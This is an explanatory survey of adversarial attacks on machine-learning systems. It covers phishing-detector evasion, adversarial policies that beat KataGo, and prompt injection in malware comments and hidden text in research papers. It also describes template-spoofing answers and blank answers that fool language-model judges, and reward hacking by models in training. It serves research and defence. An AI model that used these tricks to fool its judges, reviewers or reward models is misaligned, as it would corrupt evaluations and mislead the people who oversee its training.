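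The group first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failure reports, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. It then examined a commercial phishing detector, the source of the 100 adversarial pages that the NIST taxonomy mentions. The group counted about 9,000 uncertain samples in July 2022 alone, rather than the taxonomy's 4,600, and most were unlike anything in the training data.

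The tricks on the 100 pages took little effort and were often decades old. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reports that 25 of the pages changed the style of the company's name and 11 stretched its logo. Two researchers inferred these tactics from the pages, and only the attackers could say whether they made the changes to fool the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues end their talk on the paper by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

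Later evidence supports this. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran seven research detectors on data from about 451,000 real phishing sites and studied 6,000 of the failures by hand. One page had got past a detector by writing "facebook" in capital letters and a different font. Others had no logo, which defeats a detector that relies on the logo to identify the company a page is imitating. However, Ji and colleagues also fooled the detectors with computed changes to logos, and changes that fooled one detector often fooled others. Criminals may be avoiding computed changes because they don't need them yet.

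Contests give a rough idea of how much effort the simple approach takes. The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition ran for several years, and CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* describes the rules for one part of it. Contestants altered ten phishing pages to get each past seven detectors, for up to 70 points. The altered pages had to look exactly the same in a browser, much as altered malware must still run. The winning team used 320 queries, fewer than five for each combination of page and detector. The third-place team used 608 but submitted its solution first, while the winners submitted last. Apruzzese and colleagues, who analysed the results, note that both teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject. They add that research papers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries and ignore the time spent, which may matter more to a criminal.

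Defenders can still learn from the research on gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection that attackers may not have gradients. Such an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep the best one and repeat, which is much the same search with more guessing. A test that uses gradients therefore helps to find weaknesses that a patient attacker could reach by trial and error. Gilmer and colleagues made a related complaint about invisible changes to images, and both objections suggest that a defender should test the easiest attacks first.

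### Text addressed to the scanner

A language model can also analyze malware by reading a program's code and describing what it does. It reads the comments, function names and stored text too, so a malware author can use them to address the model directly, for instance by claiming that the file is an approved security test. This is prompt injection, as with the signs that misdirected robots. The file must still run, and adding comments doesn't interfere with that because a computer ignores them when it runs a program.

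The monotonic defence doesn't carry over to such a model, which has no fixed list of features whose weights a designer could keep from going below zero. A sentence in a file can make the rest of the code seem less suspicious. Deleting the comments before scanning would remove the easiest hiding place, but an attacker could move the same words into function names or stored text, which an analyst often needs to work out what a program is for.

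A separate scanner could instead search for text that appears to address an analyst and count it as one more sign of malware. Security researchers' test files would trigger it too, but developers of ordinary programs have little reason to tell a malware analyst that their software is safe.

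## A superhuman Go program beaten by a weak opponent

Most of the systems described so far do their task worse than a careful person would. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, from CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, mentions that some people have assumed vulnerabilities like theirs will go away as AI becomes more capable. The board game Go is a good place to check this, because the best programs have been much stronger than any human for years and an opponent can only place a stone or pass.

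In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97% of games. Amateurs can beat the new program. It uses an *adversarial policy*, a strategy developed to make a particular opponent play badly.

### Groups, liberties and eyes

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty intersections next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes it from the board. At the end, each player scores one point for each of their stones still on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones surround.

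A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but a stone placed in one of them has no liberties while the other is still open.

### How KataGo plays and learns

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The *policy* gives a probability for each possible next move, and the *value* estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then searches through possible continuations, using the policy to choose which moves to look at and the value to judge the resulting positions. Each step of this search is a *visit*, and more visits per move make the program stronger. Without search, the network that Wang and colleagues attacked played about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. They estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, it was much stronger than the best humans.

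KataGo learns by self-play, using search to choose its moves. It then trains the policy to predict the moves the search ranked highest and the value to predict who won. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network always has a better player to copy, and the search improves as the network does. By 2022, KataGo's training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor (GPU).

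### Why self-play may leave weaknesses

Self-play looks like a good way to remove weaknesses. If KataGo often lost to a certain strategy, the equally strong copy it plays against would find that strategy and keep using it, and training would correct the mistake. Adversarial training of image classifiers relies on a similar idea.

There is also some theory behind this. The *exploitability* of a strategy π measures how far the best possible opponent σ can get above an even score. If the players take each colour equally often, it is

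e(π) = max over σ of P(σ beats π) − ½

If a strategy's exploitability is zero, no opponent can win more than half the games against it in the long run, while at 0.5 some opponent wins all of them. Mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go means a strategy with zero exploitability.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the word "idealised" matters. A program that always learns the best reply to its latest version will cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever. If it instead learns the best reply to the average of all its past versions, that average approaches one third each, which nobody can exploit. Earlier researchers had argued that such cycles become less common in games like Go as players get stronger, so a program as good as KataGo should have few of them.

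Real self-play also covers only a tiny part of the game. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, while KataGo has played about 106 million training games since its public training run began in November 2020, according to its website. The network has to generalise from those games to all the others. Both players use the same network, so they share its errors. If the network wrongly rates a certain kind of group as safe, the player that could capture the group rarely tries, and the training data contains few games that would correct the mistake.

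Agents trained by self-play can learn bad habits in much simpler games too. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes one such agent in a game about collecting coins. It earned a reward of 240 playing with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with an adversary that had found its weakness. Its play relied on players always moving around each other clockwise. The researchers had to design the adversary carefully, because a simpler one ruined the game by collecting no coins.

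### An opponent trained against one victim

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary in much the same way as KataGo, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, and learned only from its own moves. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies. The adversary's search instead ran KataGo's network whenever it was KataGo's turn. This requires only the ability to run the network, which anyone with a copy of the program has.

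The adversary started with a random network, which would have lost to a strong KataGo almost every time. It therefore played an early version of KataGo first and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. Once it reached the latest version, the researchers gave KataGo more and more search.

The first adversary they trained this way exploited the scoring rules. It took one corner and left scattered stones in the areas that KataGo controlled. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them, but the computer rules that KataGo used count every stone still on the board. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after 20.4 GPU-days of training, which was 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then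 added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed.

Another adversary, trained against the patched program, found a flaw in how KataGo judged the board. Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program when the program played without search, and 95.7% of games when the program used 4,096 visits per move. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability was at least about 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

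More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million. With only 50 games, the adversary's true win rate at ten million visits could easily be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits also take more than an hour per move, even on a powerful home computer, so few people could use this as a defence.

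### Amateurs, other programs and human attackers

The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, yet almost anyone who has learned the game properly can beat the adversary. Amateurs beat it, and so did novices when the researchers put it on a public Go server for a month. This kind of circle was supposed to be rare among strong players. The adversary's losses also show that the researchers had not simply trained a better Go program than KataGo.

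Without further training, the adversary also won some games against two other superhuman programs, beating Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. These rates are low, but a player this weak should practically never beat either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo.

People were better than the adversary at using the attack against other Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unaffiliated with the team. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other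 people have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

Keeping a program secret therefore gives it only limited protection, as with image classifiers. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals practiced with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they trained a program to look for one.

### A ring that looks safe

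The second adversary's strategy is called the *cyclic attack* because it makes KataGo build a ring. In a simple example, White, the adversary, has a block of stones three lines wide and five long in the open part of the board, with two eyes inside it, so Black can never capture it. KataGo, playing Black, surrounds the block with a rectangular ring of 20 stones. The ring has 24 liberties, all on the outside, because White's stones occupy every point that touches it on the inside.

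White now surrounds the ring with safe stones and starts filling the ring's liberties. A good player would break through White's line or make two eyes while there was still room, but KataGo, as Black, plays elsewhere. When six liberties remain, White needs six more moves, so Black still has five turns in between. White's last move captures all 20 stones. Black loses those 20 points and White gains them, so the score shifts by 40.

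Real games are messier, but they follow this pattern. According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save its stones. For most of the game its network predicts a win with more than 99% confidence, and that prediction often collapses only one move before the capture.

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered what he called an oversimplified explanation in *Ars Technica article about go*, a Go forum discussion. He suspects that networks learn a method roughly like walking along a group in every direction and adding up its liberties and eyes until they reach the ends. The method works for a group shaped like a line or a tree. But a large ring has no ends, so the method "just keeps walking around the cycle over and over", counting the same liberties each time. In the example above, three laps would turn 6 liberties into 18, and the ring would seem strong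 enough to ignore. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble.

Wang and colleagues found some support for it inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The network's activity was similar up to its 25th layer but differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. Later training on cyclic positions changed the same places. So the network responds to the ring itself, although this doesn't show that it miscounts liberties in the way Wu described.

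Search can miss the danger even though it looks ahead. In the example, the capture is still 11 moves away when six liberties remain, and the search spends most of its visits on moves that the network rates highly. If the network rates the ring as safe, moves that would rescue it seem to waste a turn, so the search gives them few visits.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to counter the attack by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

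In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) retested this defence on stronger networks and also tested two other defences. Some of them had worked on the first study, and they used the same attack method. The table gives their main results and, for comparison, the figure for the undefended program. The 27% comes from the section on hand-made positions in *Adversarial policies in Go*.

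| Program attacked | Attack | KataGo-style visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
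| Nine rounds of attack and defence | "Atari" cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | "Atari" cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | New cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The hand-made positions protected KataGo against the adversary they came from, but not against later ones. Tseng and colleagues report that further training against this defence raised the original adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence had. The winning strategy was a slight variation on the old one. In February 2024, Wu added positions from two of the new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that built a larger, oblong ring, and it won more than half its games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

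One of the new attacks, the *gift attack*, doesn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, predicting that it can capture one in return. But Go's superko rule forbids repeating an earlier position of the whole board, and the adversary has arranged the stones so that the recapture would break this rule. This saves a group of the adversary's stones that was effectively dead. Training this adversary took 6% as much computing as training its victim. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. The rule hardly ever affects which move is best, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it. More search fixes this mistake more easily than the cyclic one, because the sequence is only two or three moves long.

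For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against each adversary at 256 visits, although it rarely reached 100%, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the ninth adversary beat the final KataGo in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. It had been trained for longer than the other adversaries, with 26% as much computing as KataGo.

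An adversary that hadn't taken part in the arms race could also win at low search. Tseng and colleagues trained it from an early version of the first adversary, which hadn't yet discovered the cyclic attack. The new adversary still found a cyclic attack, using less than 5% of its victim's computing. They named it after atari, the term for stones one move from capture, because it leaves many stones in that position. In one game described in *Iterated adversarial training*, it first led KataGo to form several bamboo joints, pairs of stones with a gap between them that are usually good shape. By move 102, these joints had become part of a large ring. The arms race did have some effect, since the attack nearly always failed at 4,096 visits.

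The third defence replaced the convolutional network used by KataGo and the other vulnerable programs. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points, so it might well struggle with a ring that spans half the board. A *vision transformer* can connect distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with one from scratch for 563 GPU-days and estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had not been trained against it, still beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and an adversary trained further against it won 78% at 65,536 visits.

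### A blind spot or something deeper

Most of the reliable attacks on KataGo use rings, and large rings seldom matter in ordinary games, so the most reassuring reading of these results is that KataGo has one narrow blind spot. But the researchers also came across weaknesses in how it handles passing and superko. There may be more, because they were not trying to make a complete list, and an adversary that has found one way to win has little reason to look for another.

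Wu puts more weight on what the training games contain. He estimates that the faulty count gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of natural games. Even if KataGo loses all the others, learning a correct but much harder method would raise its win rate in self-play by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training barely rewards the improvement. But against an opponent who brings about a ring in nearly every game, the same flaw gives KataGo a 97% chance of losing.

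On this view, adding the missing positions should help, and it did against every fixed attack that anyone tried. But there are many kinds of ring, which differ in size, in how firmly the stones connect, in whether the group inside is alive, and in other ways. Just ten such features with two options each would give 1,024 kinds, and a network that learned each kind separately would need examples of most of them.

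Anyone who understands the attack can tell a novice how to avoid it, and Tseng and colleagues say that their variants are all about equally easy for a human to handle. KataGo, by contrast, trained on many examples of rings and still didn't learn a rule that covered new ones. This difference is the best argument that missing data isn't the whole problem. The vision transformer was also vulnerable, so convolution isn't the whole cause either, which leaves self-play or deep learning in general as possible causes. Tseng and colleagues lean towards self-play, because a program has little incentive to explore when its opponent is identical to it.

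Missing data combined with poor generalisation probably explains the results best. It would explain why the defences worked against old attacks but failed against new ones, and why programs with different designs share the same flaw. It leaves open whether enough training would solve the problem. With the defences, attacks took more computing and were less reliable when the program used a lot of search, and Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make an attack impractical. The arms race was slow mainly because finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so faster ways of finding attacks would also help the defender. Training against a varied population of opponents, as some programs for other games do, might work better than self-play, but nobody has shown this for the cyclic attack.

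KataGo's case shows the difference between *average-case* ability, which is how well a system does against the opponents or inputs it usually meets, and *worst-case* ability, which is how well it does against the one that suits it least. People often treat the two as one. In Go, as Tseng and colleagues point out, they shouldn't conflict, because a perfect player would have both. For image classifiers, by contrast, resisting attacks tends to reduce their ordinary accuracy somewhat. The gap in Go also matters for training AI systems with other AI systems as judges, because a system in training can search for its judge's weak spots much as the adversary searched for KataGo's.

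### Networks since 2024

A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers may resist attack better than one that uses only one type. Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated the two in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). On 24 games from the original adversary, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 23.91% for the mixed network and 70.44% for a purely convolutional network of the same depth. This suggests that network design is at least part of the cause of the weakness. But that adversary was trained against KataGo, and the researchers did not train a new one against the mixed network. KataGo's own defences also looked effective until new adversaries were trained against them.

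In July 2026 the KataGo project released its first official version to support transformers, which it describes as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. KataGo's self-play began switching to them in late August. Tseng and colleagues had found their own transformer weaker than a convolutional network with the same amount of search, so KataGo's transformers may differ from theirs in other ways too, including how they handle rings.

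The project's announcements report no test of the cyclic attack on the new networks, and its ratings can't substitute for one. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks, with a variety of opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. A weakness that all the networks share would not show up in these games, because no network would be able to exploit it.

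## Automated judges that reward the wrong thing

Developers often use a language model to judge whether an answer is helpful or a research paper is good, because no fixed rules determine this and paying people to read thousands of them is slow and expensive. Anyone who learns what the judge approves of can supply that instead of good work, and a model in training can find it by trial and error. In Go, a program's misjudgements can lose it a game but can't change how the game is scored, because the rules determine who won.

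### How a language model judges

To grade an answer, software puts the question, a reference answer and the submitted answer into a template and asks the model whether the submission is correct. To rank chatbots, it shows the model two chatbots' answers to the same question and asks which is better. A chatbot's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins against a fixed rival. To review a research paper, the model reads the file along with a conference's guidelines, lists strengths and weaknesses, and often gives a score.

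AAAI-26, a large AI conference, attached an AI review to each of its 22,977 fully reviewed papers, according to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026). These reviews carried no scores, and the organisers used them alongside human reviews (Lin, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025).

There are good reasons to trust automated judges with ordinary material. On AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for individual people. Its ranking of chatbots also correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with the human ranking. But these figures measure average performance on answers that nobody had designed to fool the judge.

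### One answer to 805 questions

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested the worst case with a "null model", a program that ignores the question and always returns the same text. AlpacaEval 2.0 asks 805 questions and uses a version of GPT-4 both to write the competing answers and to judge which answer is better. The researchers first had ChatGPT write dozens of texts that praised themselves, for example by claiming to meet every criterion. With these texts, the null model won less than 1% of comparisons.

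They then wrote an answer that imitated the judge's template. A submitted answer normally sits in the middle of the template, followed by the instruction to choose a winner. This one appeared to end the real comparison and begin another, in which both chatbots had returned nothing. Given two identical blanks, the judge tended to pick the first, and the researchers had labelled the blanks so that this choice counted as a win for them. They also made the text work when the judge saw the two answers in the opposite order. It won 76.8% of the time. Adding a meaningless prefix, which they found by random search, raised the score further:

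| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified chatbot, before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

On the length-adjusted measure, the null model also beat the best entry that the benchmark's maintainers had not verified, which scored 78.5%. Without the adjustment, the null model scored 76.9%, just behind that entry's 77.6%. AlpacaEval adjusts for length to stop models from gaming judges, which tend to favour long answers. The null model gamed the judge with a short answer, so the adjustment raised its score by almost ten points.

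Keeping the questions secret wouldn't have helped, because the researchers had developed the prefix on a different, public set. They also tried two defences. The first kept the template's exact wording private, but a prefix developed on four paraphrases of the template still won 92.1% of the time on the official version, with a small Llama 3 model as judge. The second filtered out improbable text, but when the filter was set just loosely enough to pass all of GPT-4's genuine answers, it also passed the hand-written version of the attack.

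Anyone who opened the file of answers would see the same strange text 805 times, so a manual check would probably catch this version. A cheat could instead append the text to genuine answers, which Zheng and colleagues found also works. Better judges aren't necessarily safer. The hand-written text alone won less than 3% of the time with either of two Llama 3 models as the judge, and the researchers suspect those models were harder to fool because they follow instructions less well than GPT-4. Adding the random search raised the win rate to about 95% with both.

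### Blank answers marked correct

The null model needed a carefully built text, but some judges accept answers with almost no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run went wrong. They were using reinforcement learning, in which a model answers many questions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, gave the reward by comparing each answer with a reference answer. The trained model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most were phrases that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept marking them correct.

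The team then gave ten such responses, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, to a range of judges. On one collection of general questions, the judges wrongly accepted them at these rates:

| Judge | Average of the ten | Most successful one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
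| Master-RM 7B (repaired judge) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

It is odd that a judge given the right answer would accept a blank response. The errors fell substantially when Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the template, so perhaps the judge partly works out the answer itself and then approves its own answer. Having the judge reason before its verdict did not reliably help, and neither did a majority vote over several verdicts, because repeated verdicts from one model share the same error.

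Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge by retraining it on 160,000 ordinary examples plus the first sentences of 20,000 worked solutions, each labelled as wrong. The repaired judge, Master-RM, still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. A larger version of it did less well, and on another set of questions it accepted one punctuation mark as correct 5.1% of the time.

The ten responses were a fixed list, so they couldn't show how well the repair would work against a new attack. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searched for new ones automatically. Its program has a judge model predict which words would appear where the answer goes, then tests the most likely continuations. This produces fairly ordinary text that a model in training might write. The program was run on six general-purpose judges with four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, more than 90% of the questions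 had at least one discovered string that fooled the judge. This measure favors the attacker, who gets to try hundreds of strings on each question, whereas the median string worked 30.3% of the time.

The whole collection of strings succeeded against Master-RM on 2% to 10% of questions, compared with at most 0.02% for the original ten responses. The repair had therefore generalised fairly well, but Li and colleagues had found the strings on other models, and a search aimed at Master-RM might succeed more often.

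The attack was also weaker when the string was added to the end of a wrong solution instead of replacing it. The success rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a specialised grader, at most 27.5% for the general-purpose judges, and zero for Master-RM. This test is closer to what a judge would see from a cheat who wanted the answer to look legitimate.

Li and colleagues then retrained one judge on the strings they had found and used it in new training runs. With the original judge, five of ten runs on one set of mathematics problems and three of ten on an easier set collapsed into nonsense that the judge rewarded. None of the runs with the retrained judge collapsed.

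Judges that screen answers for harmful content can fail in a similar way. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an attack that gets a model to scatter emojis through a forbidden answer. The emojis change how the judge's software breaks words into pieces, so the judge may miss harmful content that a person could still easily read.

### Hidden text in research papers

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 papers by researchers from 14 universities in eight countries, The Japan Times reported. The authors had used white text or extremely small print so that human readers would not see them. Lin searched the preprint site arXiv and found 18 such papers. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with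 four strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention. Authors could have removed the text before posting a paper publicly, so 18 is a minimum.

One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin doubts this, because someone who only wanted to catch those reviewers would have no reason to ask for praise. They could ask for something useless to them, such as a review of a different paper.

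Evidence that the instructions work is mixed. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised the average rating from 5.34 to 7.99. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the instructions found in real papers, and the model ignored the part about leaving out criticism. The model's review was very positive, but so was the one it wrote without the instruction. In Lin's own test, hidden text had no effect when the user had explicitly asked for criticism.

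The next year, conference organisers used the same trick on reviewers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let its 2026 reviewers say whether they would agree to work without language models, and applied the no-AI rule only to those who had agreed. It then hid an instruction in every submitted PDF for any model reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that software picked each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. That gives over 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write both phrases by accident.

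The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having a paper considered, and ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them. Its first announcement linked the papers to all 506 reviewers, but it corrected this on 26 March. Staff checked every case by hand, and the organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation across the whole conference at 0.0001.

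They also acknowledge that the trap was easy to avoid. Word of it spread during almost the entire review period, and a reviewer could remove the instruction or reword the AI's output. The 1% is therefore a poor measure of how many reviewers used AI, since it mostly covers those who pasted in a paper and copied the AI's answer.

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. In their tests, models inserted a made-up citation 98.6% of the time, and over 94% of those reviews still contained it after another model paraphrased them. Lin cites what appear to be the same figures as evidence that hidden instructions work, but it is probably easier to make a model add a harmless phrase than change its assessment of a paper.

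The authors and the organisers both exploited the difference between what a page shows and what its file contains. A person sees the printed page, while a model usually receives the text stored in the file, including text in white. Rao and colleagues describe a font that displays each letter as a different one, so that the page shows an innocent sentence while the file contains an instruction. Lin recommends comparing the stored text with the text that software can read from an image of the page. This check would expose both the authors' and the organisers' instructions.

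People can also mistake a conference's hidden instructions for the authors' own. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, hid instructions in its papers later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer found one of these instructions when he converted a paper to a Word document. He assumed that the authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection after finding a hidden instruction in a second paper.

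### Papers rewritten for an AI reader

Conferences can ban hidden text in papers, but they can hardly stop researchers from improving their prose. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had a program rewrite papers to get better reviews from an AI reviewer without changing the science. The program could freely rewrite sections such as the abstract, introduction and discussion, and could rephrase the methods without changing any facts, but it couldn't alter the data, figures, equations or results. For up to eight rounds, it revised the paper, read new AI reviews and planned its next changes, keeping the best version so far.

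Across three AI reviewers (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini), the average score rose by 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Some papers moved from the rejection range across the borderline for acceptance. Revisions that changed how the reviewers interpreted the work, such as a longer discussion or a new account of related research, raised scores much more than polishing sentences did. Drawing attention to strengths worked reliably, but arguing against criticisms often backfired. The reviewers also sometimes treated a limitation as solved when the paper had only discussed it.

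Yang and colleagues accept that a clearer paper may deserve a slightly better score. But clarity alone is hard to credit for a gain of more than a point with no new evidence, especially since ordinary polishing raised scores much less. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) mentions another study in which rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. Yang's program probably achieved more because it received feedback on which changes raised the reviewer's score.

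### When the system in training is the attacker

Training also repeats a cycle of attempts and scores, usually many thousands of times. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, the simulated robot hand from the first section learned to fool human judges this way. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. A *reward model*, which predicts how people will rate something, learned from their choices, and training then adjusted the hand's movements to raise the predicted rating. On camera, the hand looked like it was grasping the ball when it was only hovering in front of it, so hovering earned the reward. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

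Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how such a failure develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). One of their methods was *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means harder optimisation. They measured this by how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's usual ones, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, it is

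KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward closely followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example:

| Distance d | Answers to choose from (n) | True reward |
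|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

The reward model's score keeps rising past d = 5, so a developer who sees only the scores would have no reason to stop there. At first, the highest-scoring answers are mostly the best ones. Once all the leading answers are good, the top score increasingly goes to the answer whose quality the reward model overestimates most.

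With these example values, nobody could reach the peak by sampling answers, so choosing the best of a few hundred would be fairly safe. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from where it started. Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve for reinforcement learning, with ln d in place of the second d, but the true reward still rose and then fell. The problem was less severe with larger reward models. Their "true" reward came from another, larger reward model, because paying humans to rate so many answers wasn't feasible. The experiment therefore shows what happens when one model is optimised against an imperfect copy of another, and doesn't measure human satisfaction directly.

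### Which loophole training finds first

A judge may have many flaws, and training won't necessarily find the largest. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple way to predict the first one. Training can only reinforce an empty answer if the model sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They multiply the two rates by the number of answers in each training step, and call the result *exposure*:

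exposure = N × (rate of writing it) × (rate of accepting it)

The runs had 256 answers per step. Suppose a model writes one empty phrase in 3% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. The phrase's exposure is 256 × 0.03 × 0.6, or about 4.6 undeserved rewards per step. Another phrase, which the judge accepts 90% of the time but the model writes in only 1% of its answers, has an exposure of about 2.3. Training should favor the first phrase, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

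In the main experiments, a model began to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first phrase it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The phrase that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs. The more accurate of two related judges was also easier to exploit. It graded 97.9% of a test set correctly, compared with 93.3% for the other judge, but on hard questions models exploited it in all three runs and exploited the other in one of three.

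Models exploited the judge only when the questions were hard. The training method scores each answer relative to seven others on the same question. If the judge accepts one of the eight, that answer gets a weight of about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. When a model can't solve a problem, a single blank answer that the judge happens to accept therefore has a large effect on its training.

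However, the researchers first had to train the model on examples of the empty phrases. Without this training, it produced such phrases in only 19 of 174,760 answers and never learned to exploit the judge in 300 training steps. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and the runs were short, so larger projects may behave differently. Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed without any such preparation.

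### Gaming by reasoning models

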